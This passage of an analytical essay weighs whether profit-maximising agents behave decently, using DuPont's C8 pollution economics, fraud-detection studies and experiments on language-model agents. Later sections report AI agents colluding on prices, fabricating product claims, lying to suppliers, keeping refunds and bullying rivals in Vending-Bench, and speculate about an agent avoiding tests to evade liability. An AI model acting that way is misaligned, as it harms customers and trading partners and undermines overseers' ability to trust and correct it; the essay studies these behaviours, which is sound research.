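To compare the options as they stood in 1984, Shapira and Zingales discount later sums at 9.8%, the interest rate on US Treasury bills at the time. They assume that the incinerator's running costs would rise with inflation, which people expected to be 4.2% a year, so they discount those costs at the difference, 5.6%. In millions of dollars, the incinerator would have cost

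1 + 1/0.056 ≈ 19.

A deliberately low estimate of the damage to health is $369 million, so the incinerator was plainly worth building for the community as a whole. But DuPont's shareholders had to weigh the incinerator's cost only against what the company might pay if someone found out. The main payments are below, in millions of dollars. The last column is adjusted for expected inflation but not discounted for delay.

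| Payment | Amount | Value in 1984 at 9.8% | Adjusted for inflation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking-water settlement, 2005 | 107 | 15 | 45 |
| Health study and medical monitoring, agreed in the same settlement | 350 | 49 | 148 |
| Penalty for withholding information, 2005 | 16.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Settlement of 3,500 injury claims, 2017 | 670 | 31 | 172 |
| Total | about 1,140 | about 100 | about 370 |

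At 9.8%, if discovery were certain, the incinerator would have saved the company an expected 100 for every 19 it cost. It was therefore worth buying only if the chance of getting caught was above 19%.

A more patient company would have found an incinerator worthwhile at a lower chance of discovery. If it had valued a dollar in 2017 the same as a dollar in 1984, after adjusting for inflation, the penalties would have come to about 370, and an incinerator running until 2013 would have cost about 30. The break-even chance of discovery is then about 8%, and even a perfectly patient profit maximiser would have kept polluting if it thought discovery was less likely than that.

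Shapira and Zingales argue that the chance must have looked lower than 19%, because DuPont's victims needed a lot of luck. A farming family whose cattle had died found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to search their files. DuPont's staff had not realised lawyers could search their personal emails on the company's servers. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a poison to claim the cost of medical check-ups without proving they were ill. The victims' lawyers used $70 million from an earlier settlement to pay residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview, which produced the evidence for the much larger settlement in 2017. If these four events were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all four was 6.25%.

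This argument relies too much on hindsight. The particular route by which a secret comes out nearly always looks unlikely afterwards, but a company gets caught if any route works. With four independent routes, each with a 6.25% chance, the chance of exposure would be about 23%, and the incinerator would have been a good investment. Official records are better evidence that the odds of getting caught were low. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency briefly offered chemical companies reduced penalties for reporting risks they had kept quiet about. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

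The 19% figure also depends on how much the incinerator would have prevented. C8 had been escaping since 1951, so an incinerator bought in 1984 could not have prevented every claim. If it had prevented only half the payments, the break-even chance would have been 38%. But the tally stops in 2017, and DuPont may have to pay more. Another $1 billion paid in 2024 would lower the break-even chance only from 19% to about 15% at the 1984 interest rate, but from 8% to about 5% for the perfectly patient company.

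Shapira and Zingales conclude that polluting may well have maximised value for shareholders when DuPont chose it. That seems right, though the choice is much closer for a perfectly patient company than for an impatient one.

DuPont also tried to keep its chance of having to pay low. A company lawyer held workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about C8. When the company's scientists asked for money to study C8's effects in 1991, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". DuPont had set a community safety guideline of one part per billion. After measurements exceeded it, a team that included DuPont's own specialists replaced it with a guideline of 150 parts per billion. The company also hired two former senior EPA officials to deal with regulators.

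Delay helped DuPont almost as much as secrecy did. If the payments had come ten years earlier, they would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the break-even chance would have been 7.4%.

### Who can punish a company

DuPont's executives seem to have had little reason to fear that polluting would damage their own reputations. By 2003, when the press began to take an interest, 19 of the 29 people who had sat on the company's board in 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched news coverage for the executives who had sent or received the documents and found mentions of only the chief medical officer. The chief executive for most of the 2000s wrote a book about sustainable business and later chaired Bank of America and Shell.

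Losing its reputation can be very expensive for a company. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examines 585 firms that American regulators pursued between 1978 and 2002 for misrepresenting their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm. The firms lost over 7.5 times as much through damage to their reputations, which the paper defines as the present value of lost sales and of higher costs for finance and contracts.

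Firms that pollute do not suffer a comparable loss of reputation. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that firms that broke environmental laws lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them. The sample covered 478 violations, and share prices fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported them, according to the asset manager Mirova's *Do polluting firms pay a reputational price, or just the fine?* Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer data and found smaller falls in share prices and an average reputational penalty that was again too small to distinguish from zero. The study of British regulators' fines also found that firms lost reputation when they harmed customers but not when they harmed outsiders.

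Trading partners punish a dishonest company simply by protecting themselves, even if they aren't angry and don't care about justice. A bank that learns a borrower has faked its accounts will charge more interest, and suppliers may demand cash in advance. But someone who buys a non-stick pan learns nothing bad about the pan from hearing that DuPont polluted a river in West Virginia. To punish DuPont, she would have to give up a product she likes for the sake of strangers, and her boycott alone would make almost no difference. She is in the same position as Gauthier's egoists, none of whom would pay for cleaner air.

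Trading partners may take the company's side if they depend on it more than it depends on them. DuPont was the biggest employer near the plant. After the farming family sued DuPont, people shunned them at church, and the local press attacked the plaintiffs and their lawyers.

These averages cover only violations that came to light, and many were presumably far less serious than DuPont's. A shocking enough scandal might still drive customers away, but a company that forecasts well would not expect ordinary pollution to.

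### How much fraud stays hidden

The chance of getting caught is harder to measure than the penalties, because nobody can directly count frauds that stay hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimate their number indirectly in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* In late 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal that also brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen had audited about a fifth of America's large listed companies. Those companies had to find new auditors, while journalists and investors searched their accounts for similar fraud.

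The researchers looked at frauds that began before this happened and came to light by the end of 2003, comparing 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. Suppose both groups were equally likely to have committed fraud, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients. If fraud then emerged at 3% of those clients but only 1% of the other companies, ordinary scrutiny must catch one fraud in three.

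Their best estimate is that 33% of frauds are detected, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The true rate may be lower, because some frauds probably went undetected even under the extra scrutiny. In an average year, 3.4% of large listed companies are caught in securities fraud. Dividing that by 0.33, they estimated that about 10% commit it.

Andersen's clients had looked no worse than other companies on eight measures of fraud or the risk of it between 1998 and 2000, and there was no significant difference in 2004–2006 either, after the panic had passed. This is evidence against the concern that they were unusually dishonest to begin with, which would make ordinary detection look worse than it is. A more serious weakness is that one of the two measures behind the best estimate uses only 21 frauds. Broader measures put the detection rate at around half. The frauds are also only alleged,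 because the companies settled before a court could rule on intent. In a 2014 draft, Dyck and colleagues had instead estimated that only a quarter of frauds were detected and that one large company in seven was committing fraud.

A rough calculation combines detection with the penalties. It gives both kinds of wrongdoing a one-in-three chance of discovery and ignores delay.

| | Accounting fraud | Environmental violation |
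|---|---|---|
| Average legal penalty | $23.5 million | $13.2 million |
| Average loss of reputation | about $176 million | close to zero |
| Expected cost | about $67 million | about $4 million |

The environmental figure leaves out clean-up costs, and the detection rate for pollution could be quite different, but the gap is still large. A practice that gained the company $20 million would be a bad investment if it were accounting fraud but a good one if it were pollution.

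### Blunders and profitable choices

Accounting fraud appears to be a bad investment for companies, yet a tenth of large companies commit it. Dyck and colleagues estimate that fraud costs a company 25% of its market value if it comes to light and 11% even if it doesn't. Their explanation is that managers who own little of the company may break the law to enrich themselves, even when the company loses by it. Short-term pay can encourage this. An agent that cared only about the company's long-run profit would avoid most such frauds, which supports the optimists' view.

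The same reply is harder to make for DuPont, though it has some support. The memo about the 1984 meeting left out important findings, and its writer recorded a consensus that C8 was not a health hazard at low levels. The lawyer who later questioned DuPont's chief executive came to believe he had not known the worst at the time. In an earlier version of *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales ruled out ignorance, bad luck and bad governance as explanations. In 2026 they are more cautious and find no clear evidence that senior managers consciously decided to harm anyone. How large a penalty the executives expected in 1984 is also uncertain. DuPont staff called C8 the company's "number one legal issue", but Shapira and Zingales date this remark to the 1980s in one passage and the early 1990s in another.

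However, DuPont set strict exposure limits for its workers and checked that it was meeting them, while the 1984 memo contains no such assurance about the neighbours drinking the water. A company that had simply failed to see the danger would have neglected both groups. The policy also outlasted the managers who chose it. When 3M stopped supplying C8 in the early 2000s, DuPont began to make its own.

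Better evidence could separate mistakes from calculated choices. The 1984 memo included the price of the incinerator, but nobody has found a similar estimate of the probability and cost of lawsuits, which would show that the executives had weighed one against the other. It would also help to know who gained. A profit-maximising company would not choose a fraud that enriches managers at shareholders' expense, but most of DuPont's directors had bonuses that depended on its earnings, and its executives held share options. Researchers can also observe what happens when the law changes. American subsidiaries polluted more after the *Bestfoods* ruling gave their parent companies better protection from liability, and a company that pollutes by mistake has no reason to pollute more because somebody else will pay.

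The executives' state of mind matters less than it seems, though, for predicting what a true profit maximiser would do. DuPont may have adopted a profitable policy without calculating that it would be profitable. If so, an agent that calculated correctly would have chosen the same policy for its profitability.

### From companies to AI agents

The findings about victims should apply fairly well to AI agents, because they concern an agent's surroundings more than its mind. If an AI ran a chemical plant, people downstream would have no more power over it than over DuPont's. A bank would still charge more if it caught the AI faking accounts, and long delays would still weaken penalties.

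An AI agent that does harm may be less likely to be discovered than a company, because companies employ people who can report what they see. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that employees, journalists and industry regulators exposed fraud in large American companies more than investors, auditors or the main financial regulator did. The C8 story came out partly because a 3M employee took concerns to the regulator, though an insider at DuPont later admitted keeping quiet to protect the pay that supported his family. An AI agent would not have that reason for silence, but one that wanted only profit would have no reason to report itself, and a company with few human staff would have few potential whistleblowers.

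Written records could make up for this. DuPont's emails badly damaged its defence in court, and an AI agent's messages and instructions can be stored in full and searched automatically. But these records make discovery more likely only if someone other than the agent and its owner can read them.

A single agent would also know everything that DuPont kept in separate departments, including the toxicologists' results, the lawyers' fears and the price of the incinerator, so it would make fewer blunders. But it would find it harder to plead ignorance. To win punitive damages, the victims' lawyers had to show that DuPont had consciously disregarded the danger, and this is easier to show of an agent that can be proved to have had all the facts. The agent might respond by deciding not to run the tests, as DuPont did in 1991.

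Uncertainty about penalties may restrain people more than it would restrain a profit maximiser that cares only about expected earnings. Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, could explain very little of the variation in environmental penalties and found support for the view that they are highly unpredictable. A cautious manager might stay well within the law for fear of an enormous fine, while the profit maximiser needs to know only the average fine and how often companies pay it.

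Researchers can rerun an AI agent's decision, which they cannot do with a company's. A developer can put the same agent a thousand times through the decision DuPont faced at its May 1984 meeting, changing only the odds of discovery or the fine, and see when it buys the incinerator. The results would separate mistakes from calculated choices far better than an old memo can, provided the agent does not realise it is being tested.

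## Whether a longer horizon leads to better conduct

Developers can rerun an agent's decision, changing only how far ahead the agent looks. Optimists expect the agent to treat people better as its horizon grows, while critics expect an improvement only where those people can affect its later income. Companies have produced some evidence by experimenting on their customers and changing how they pay their executives, and researchers have run many cheaper experiments on language models.

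### Google's experiments on advertising

Google earns money when people click on the ads beside its search results. Showing more ads brings in more money in the short term, but people may also learn that the ads are not worth looking at. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, call a lasting fall in how likely users are to interact with ads "ads blindness", and a lasting rise "ads sightedness".

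Companies usually test a change by showing two random groups of users different versions of a page for a short time and comparing the results. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) points out that this measures only the effect during the experiment, which can differ from the effect once users have adapted to the change.

To measure what users had learned, the Google team showed one group more ads than another for several weeks, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier. The team also compared people who had been in the experiment throughout with people who joined for a single day. Both groups saw the same number of ads that day, so a difference in clicks again measured learning. This second method let the team track how learning grew while the experiment was still running.

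Google then halved its advertising on mobile devices, according to a blog post about this research, *Focus on the Long-term* (2022). When a company adds more ads, it has to use worse ones, so people gradually look at and click on ads less, and come back less often. Showing fewer ads therefore earned Google less money at first but more in the long run.

Google clearly treated its users better because it looked further ahead, but it didn't need to be very patient. Suppose that showing fewer ads costs a company 4 a month from the start, and that after six months users click more on the remaining ads, bringing in an extra 6 a month. With a monthly discount factor of δ, the change is profitable if 6δ⁶ ≥ 4, so δ must be at least about 0.93, which is a discount rate of at most about 125% a year. Most companies are already that patient, but they lack a measurement of how users learn to respond to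 ads. Google's experiments therefore support better forecasting at least as much as longer horizons.

Users also had unusual power, because each could reduce Google's income by ignoring an ad, without complaining or even noticing that their habits had changed. Experiments like these would not protect people from an ad for a worthless medicine if they kept clicking on it.

### Companies that narrowly adopted long-term pay

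Good management might make a company both patient and decent, so comparing patient companies with impatient ones does not easily show whether patience improves conduct. Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal's *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (2017) addresses this problem by studying close shareholder votes at American companies on proposals to tie executives' pay to long-term results. A company where 51% of votes favour the proposal is probably much like one where 49% do, so a narrow result assigns long-term incentives almost at random.

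Flammer and Bansal collected 808 of these proposals from 1997 to 2012 and compared companies where the proposal narrowly passed with those where it narrowly failed. Where it passed, the company's market value rose and its operating performance later improved. The company also invested more in innovation and in its relationships with stakeholders, such as its employees.

The survey of financial executives by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal did not settle whether managers would treat people better if they thought further ahead. This study suggests that they would, at least where they have been neglecting people whose goodwill is valuable. It is probably the best field evidence for the optimists' view.

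The result is harder to extend to profitable harm. Researchers usually measure stakeholder relationships with ratings based on company policies and known controversies, which would miss a secret like the one DuPont kept while it had a good reputation. The votes also moved executives from short horizons to somewhat longer ones, so we can learn little from them about what happens when an already patient company becomes more patient.

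### Discount factors and gossip

Language models let researchers set the horizon directly. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had groups of nine agents play a game in which a donor can give up 1 so that its partner gains 5. The same two agents never meet again, so the partner cannot return the favour, but each agent alternates between giving and receiving. The researchers told the agents the discount factor and instructed them to maximise their own discounted total.

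In some runs, the partner also posted a public message about the donor, which could range from praise to harsh criticism. Suppose agents refuse to help anyone known to have refused others. An agent that gives then gives up 1 now but can still receive 5 when it is next a recipient, so giving is worthwhile if 5δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.2. Without messages, nobody else would hear about a refusal, so a selfish agent should never give.

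The table has the share of turns in which donors gave, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Gossip, δ = 0.1 | Gossip, δ = 0.5 | Gossip, δ = 0.99 | No gossip, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 27% | 90% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% | 0% |
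| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99% | 36% |

The first two models behave much as the theory predicts for a selfish agent. They give almost nothing when the future hardly counts and are generous when it counts a lot. GPT-4o mini gives regardless of the discount factor, so its generosity depends little on patience.

The last column gives reason to doubt that patience alone is enough, since six of the eight models gave nothing at a δ of 0.99 when nobody would hear what they did. A fixed ending had a similar effect. When the agents knew that the game would last exactly 36 rounds, the four reasoning models (the first four in the table) gave at most 2% of the time, even with gossip. Vanderschraaf's traders, who know that nobody will live to make more than a million agreements, have the same reason to cheat from the start.

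The agents' only stake in the future was a number in their instructions, so the experiment tests how models reason about patience. The instructions also explained how to look for an equilibrium. When the researchers left that explanation out, o4-mini and the DeepSeek reasoning model still gave every time at a δ of 0.99.

Gossip can be false, as when one Qwen agent publicly condemned a donor who had in fact given. Zhu and colleagues also added pairs of attackers who never gave, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they checked what they read against their own experience.

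The researchers also tested a market with six sellers and six buyers, which is closer to the carmaker's position. A good product costs the seller 1 more to make than a bad one, and buyers can pay 1 for a standard version or 3 for a customised one. When the DeepSeek reasoning model played every part, sellers made good products 11% of the time without public reviews and 99% of the time with them. Sellers' average payoff rose from about 1.1 to 1.9, and buyers' from about 1.1 to 2.9. The discount factor was high in both versions, so the reviews caused the improvement.

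### Games that may end at any time

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, shortened the horizon by raising the chance that a game would end after each round. They used the same payoffs as in the case of the two firms with their crates. With these payoffs, a player facing a grim trigger should cooperate as long as the chance of ending is no more than 50%. The language models played each other and ten simple programmed strategies, and players with higher scores became more numerous in the next phase of the tournament.

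| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the small differences mean little, but Gemini's fall from 77% to 2% is hard to explain by luck. In the last tournament, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and GPT-4o mini died out. Something similar could happen in business if owners replace agents that earn less than their rivals. An agent that behaves decently at every horizon may then survive only where the horizon is long.

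Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, found that language models responded much less to the horizon than people did. They repeated an earlier experiment, using six language models in place of people. As the chance of another round rose from zero to 50% and then 75%, people's cooperation rate rose from 9% to 27% and then 38%, while the models' average rose from 33% to 38% and stayed there.

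Individual models differed widely from that average. Claude 3.5 cooperated nearly every time, while o1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever did, even with a 75% chance of another round. Wording also mattered more than it should have. The models cooperated 16% of the time when told that the game would last one round and 33% when told that there was no chance of a second round, although the two descriptions mean the same thing. Claude 3.5's rate rose from 37.5% to 100%.

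The conflict with the gossip experiment probably has several causes. A 75% chance of another round means four rounds on average, far fewer than a δ of 0.99 implies. Players' reputations did not follow them to the next partner. With Zheng and colleagues' payoffs, cooperation required a δ of at least (100 − 65)/(100 − 35), or about 0.54, so raising the chance of another round from zero to 50% gave a selfish player no reason to change. At 75%, cooperating made sense only for a player who expected the partner to cooperate too.

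The results look more consistent when we follow one model across studies. GPT-4o mini cooperated almost every time, both with a δ of 0.1 and with a 75% chance of the game ending. By contrast, o4-mini almost never cooperated in Lu and colleagues' games, where no reputation was at stake, but it gave 98% of the time when others would hear about its choice and future payoffs counted. A developer could therefore expect a longer horizon to improve o4-mini's conduct when others will hear about it, but to make little difference to GPT-4o mini's.

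### Longer memories and reminders of the future

An agent needs some memory to reward good treatment and punish bad, but a longer memory can hurt. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play together for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each one. They kept the horizon long and varied how many past rounds the agents could see.

Liu and colleagues tested seven models in four games, giving 28 combinations. In ten of these, the agents cooperated at least 95% of the time however much they remembered. In the other 18, the researchers report that longer memory reduced cooperation. Some of the declines were small, such as Mistral-7B's fall from 38% to 35% in a game about trust. Others were large, such as GPT-OSS-20B's fall in the prisoner's dilemma from 92% when it could see two rounds to 21% when it could see eighty.

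An agent with a long record of past rounds keeps rereading old betrayals, and one defection can set off retaliation that adds more betrayals to the record. When Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented cooperation, much of the real cooperation returned, so the record's content mattered more than its length. Reasoning before acting could also reduce cooperation. In one game with eighty rounds of memory, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when it answered at once but only 7% of the time when it first wrote out its reasoning.

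These agents also reduced their own income. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B's earnings fell from 8.59 to 5.19 as its memory grew from two rounds to eighty. An agent that maximised its long-run income would have forgiven more.

Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from one game. With eighty rounds of memory, its cooperation in the trust game rose from 35% to 100%, although none of the training examples came from that game. This suggests that looking ahead caused some of the increase. But 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate. A better test would put the model in a game that was about to end, where looking ahead favours defection.

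In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler remedy, adding one sentence to the instructions to remind the agent that the best move for a single round may not earn the highest total over the whole game. Without the reminder, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B often treated each of 30 rounds as the only one. It defected because defecting always earns more in a single round, without considering how the opponent would respond later.

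With the reminder, Qwen became better at telling its opponents apart. It already cooperated more often with generous opponents than with extortionate ones, and the gap grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. The reminder did not help a model without special training in reasoning. Giving an agent a long-term goal therefore doesn't ensure that it will think about the long term when it chooses.

Jung and colleagues also tested single-round games. Their reasoning models cooperated about 12 percentage points more often when the choice would go on a public record. In private, these models sometimes defected more against partners with the best possible reputation than against partners with a slightly worse one. The difference was small, but we would expect it from an agent looking for partners who are easy to cheat.

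### Reputation penalties in a marketplace

Sellers in a real marketplace often cannot tell which lie lost them a customer. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had four language models write product listings for competing merchants, using data from real catalogues. Although the models were instructed to be honest, 63–80% of the features they added to the listings had no basis in the products' records.

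The simulated platform could not check these claims. It lowered a merchant's star rating when complaints rose above the level that honest sellers receive by mistake, and merchants with lower ratings sold less in later rounds. An agent that looked a few rounds ahead therefore had a good reason to stop lying, but the penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote.

The merchants changed their behaviour when the researchers also gave them a short note after each fall in their rating. The note told the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have hurt them, but didn't mention honesty. When the note stayed in the merchant's memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two, compared with merchants who faced no penalty. When the note was removed after the rating recovered,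 the merchants started lying again.

Yang and colleagues call this self-interested honesty, and the relapses fit that description. A neutral note given at the same times had no effect. But every merchant who received the note advising them to reconsider also faced the penalty of lost sales, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the change.

The researchers also calculated that a perfectly rational liar could keep complaints just below the level that triggers a penalty by misleading only about 2% of buyers. Language models instructed to try this lied far too much, and their ratings collapsed. A well-calibrated merchant would therefore deceive far fewer buyers than these models did, but it would still deceive some.

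### How patience keeps prices high

Buyers benefit from sellers' patience in these markets because buyers are the ones who punish sellers. Sellers can also punish one another, to keep prices high.

Suppose that n identical sellers would together earn M a month if they all charged the monopoly price, which is the price a single seller would choose. Each gets M/n. A seller who charges slightly less takes nearly all the customers and earns almost M for a month. Then the others notice and cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again. Keeping the price high is worth (M/n)/(1 − δ), so each seller does so when

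(M/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ M, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With two sellers the threshold is 0.5, the same as for honest trade between the two firms with their crates. With ten it is 0.9. A discount rate of 10% a year means a monthly δ of about 0.992, which could support the monopoly price among up to 126 sellers, provided they could all see one another's prices. Such cooperation is called collusion, and it may be explicit, as in a cartel whose members agree on a price, or tacit, where each seller expects the others to retaliate.

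When sellers charge the monopoly price, customers lose more than the sellers gain. Suppose a product costs 4 to make and customers buy 16 − p units at a price of p. Competition drives the price down to 4, and customers buy 12 units. At the monopoly price of 10, they buy 6, and the sellers earn a profit of 36. Customers lose that 36 by paying more for the units they still buy. They lose another 18 by going without 6 units that were worth more to them than the 4 each cost to make.

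Customers also have little power to punish the sellers. They can buy less, but the sellers allowed for that when they set the price. Customers can see the price but not the threat of retaliation that keeps it high. More openness may even make matters worse. Although public reviews expose sellers who ship bad products, public prices show rivals who is offering a discount, and the faster those rivals can respond, the less a seller gains by undercutting them.

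### Pricing algorithms that learned to collude

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs can learn this pattern by trial and error. Two programs with a discount factor of 0.95 set prices in a simulated market and could communicate only through those prices. On average, their profits ended up about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices.

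That looks very much like a price war meant to discourage undercutting. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn it, and they did less well in larger groups. With four sellers, profits rose only about 56% of the way to the monopoly level.

Language models can skip most of that learning. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in a similar market. The instructions were to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion, but the agents soon charged well above the competitive price. Some of their written plans mentioned wanting to avoid price wars. Small changes in the instructions' wording affected how high prices went.

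Rogelberg (2025) reports in *'Artificial stupidity' made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* that researchers at the Wharton School and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology later found trading programs colluding in simulated financial markets. Traders make more money as a group if none of them trades too aggressively on what they know. The programs learned to hold back in two ways.

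In one version, the programs traded cautiously until a large enough swing in the market made them all trade aggressively. The threat of that aggressive trading kept each program cautious, just as the threat of a price war keeps a seller's prices up. In the other version, which the study calls "artificial stupidity", a program that lost money on a risky trade gave up that kind of trade for good, even when it would usually have been profitable. Every program learned the same excessive caution, so they all earned more than they would have in competition.

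Only the first version depends on a threat about the future, so making agents short-sighted would not prevent every kind of collusion. The programs also present a legal problem, because regulators usually look for evidence that traders or sellers communicated, and Itay Goldstein, one of the study's authors, told Rogelberg that nothing in the programs' code refers to collusion.

### How easily collusion breaks down

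Artificial stupidity works only while all the traders make the same mistake. A trader that kept experimenting would discover that aggressive trading is profitable, and better learners should do so sooner. But companies may buy their agents from the same few suppliers. Michael Clements of the US Government Accountability Office warns that many AI models learn from the same data, which could lead them to buy and sell at the same time. Shared data could also lead them to make the same mistakes.

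Language models' collusion can depend heavily on their instructions. In Lu and colleagues' pricing game, untuned copies of GPT-4o charged a markup over the competitive price that was about five sixths smaller when the instructions stressed undercutting than when they stressed long-run profit. Even with only three runs under each instruction, the difference is large enough to suggest that the agents had not worked out that high prices served them best, since a profit maximiser would have reached that conclusion under either instruction.

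Unequal patience also makes collusion harder. By the reasoning above, a seller keeps the price high only if its share of the monopoly profit is at least 1 − δ. If one of two sellers has a δ of 0.9 and the other a δ of 0.3, the first needs at least a tenth of the profit and the second at least seven tenths. Under an equal split, the impatient seller would undercut. The two could still collude if the patient seller accepted, say, a quarter of the profit, but sellers who cannot talk to each other may never find such an arrangement.

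If a regulator required sellers' agents to be short-sighted, with a discount factor δ below 0.5, two sellers could not trust each other to keep prices high. The two firms exchanging crates could not trust each other to send sound parts either, because honest trade has the same threshold. The regulator would do better to leave the agents patient and make discounts harder for rivals to see, while keeping reviews of product quality public.

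## What AI agents do when told to maximise profit

A pricing program only sets prices, but an agent that runs a whole business also negotiates with suppliers, answers complaints and writes to its rivals. It therefore has far more opportunities to cheat, and it deals with more people who could punish it for cheating. Andon Labs has tested more than sixty models in this role with Vending-Bench 2, its simulated vending machine business, and has published their earnings along with extracts from some models' private reasoning.

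### A year with a vending machine

Each model starts with $500 and has one simulated year. It searches for suppliers, orders from them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. A model goes out of business if it can't pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. In Andon Labs' simulation, some suppliers are dishonest, others can go bankrupt, and unhappy customers write in to demand refunds. Andon Labs tells the model that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count.

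In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They may email one another, trade and make agreements, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a contest in July. The models went by human names, and each knew that its rivals were AIs but not which ones. They could also write to their "management", which always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it, but never did act.

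These rules in effect set the discount factor δ to 1 through the final day and 0 afterwards, so a dollar earned in the first week counts as much as a dollar earned in the last, and a dollar earned after that counts for nothing. A profit maximiser would therefore protect a good supplier's trust for most of the year but might cheat that supplier at the end.

Early models struggled to do the job at all. Petersson (2025) found in *Vending-Bench* that every model he tested failed in some runs. Models forgot their orders, misread delivery schedules or got stuck in "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. According to Futurism, another agent ran a real kiosk in a newspaper's offices and went broke by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. By 2026 the leading models were ending the simulated year with many times their starting money, and the more interesting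 question became how they made it.

### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs found Opus 4.6 "highly motivated to win", Inc. reports. It fixed prices with rivals, lied to suppliers about exclusivity and took advantage of a competitor in desperate trouble. It also offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then decided to keep the money. Its successor, Opus 4.7, behaved similarly and earned $10,937.

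Andon Labs tested Opus 4.8 in May and reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that it showed none of the lying or bullying seen in earlier models. It still joined cartels, though less often. In one game it agreed to fix prices, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and warned a rival who had cut his prices that he would be the first to go under in a price war. It also earned much less than earlier Opus and Sonnet models.

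Lying reappeared in June with Claude Fable 5. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model invented a lower quote to put pressure on a supplier, and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate his prices. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten. Fable 5 still earned less than Opus 4.7, and in the arena it finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

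### A cartel broken for one cent

Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182 in July, the highest balance at the time. It also proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games and paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds across them, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had announced days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Evidently, a model can do well in its developer's tests and still behave badly in a different one.

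One of these cartels did not last long. Opus 5 was competing with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but didn't report it, reasoning that Sol had been competitive, not fraudulent. Сизов reports that when Opus matched the $2.14, Sol complained to management and demanded a penalty.

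Sol's one-cent price cut could have been a sound calculation. At $2.15, each seller would earn 65 cents a bottle on about a third of the sales. At $2.14, Sol could earn 64 cents on nearly all of them, or almost three times as much. If its rivals had responded by permanently cutting their prices to cost, Sol would have lost that extra profit within two days. But Opus only matched the new price, which cost each seller one cent a bottle. At that rate, Sol would take about four months to lose what it had gained in a single day.

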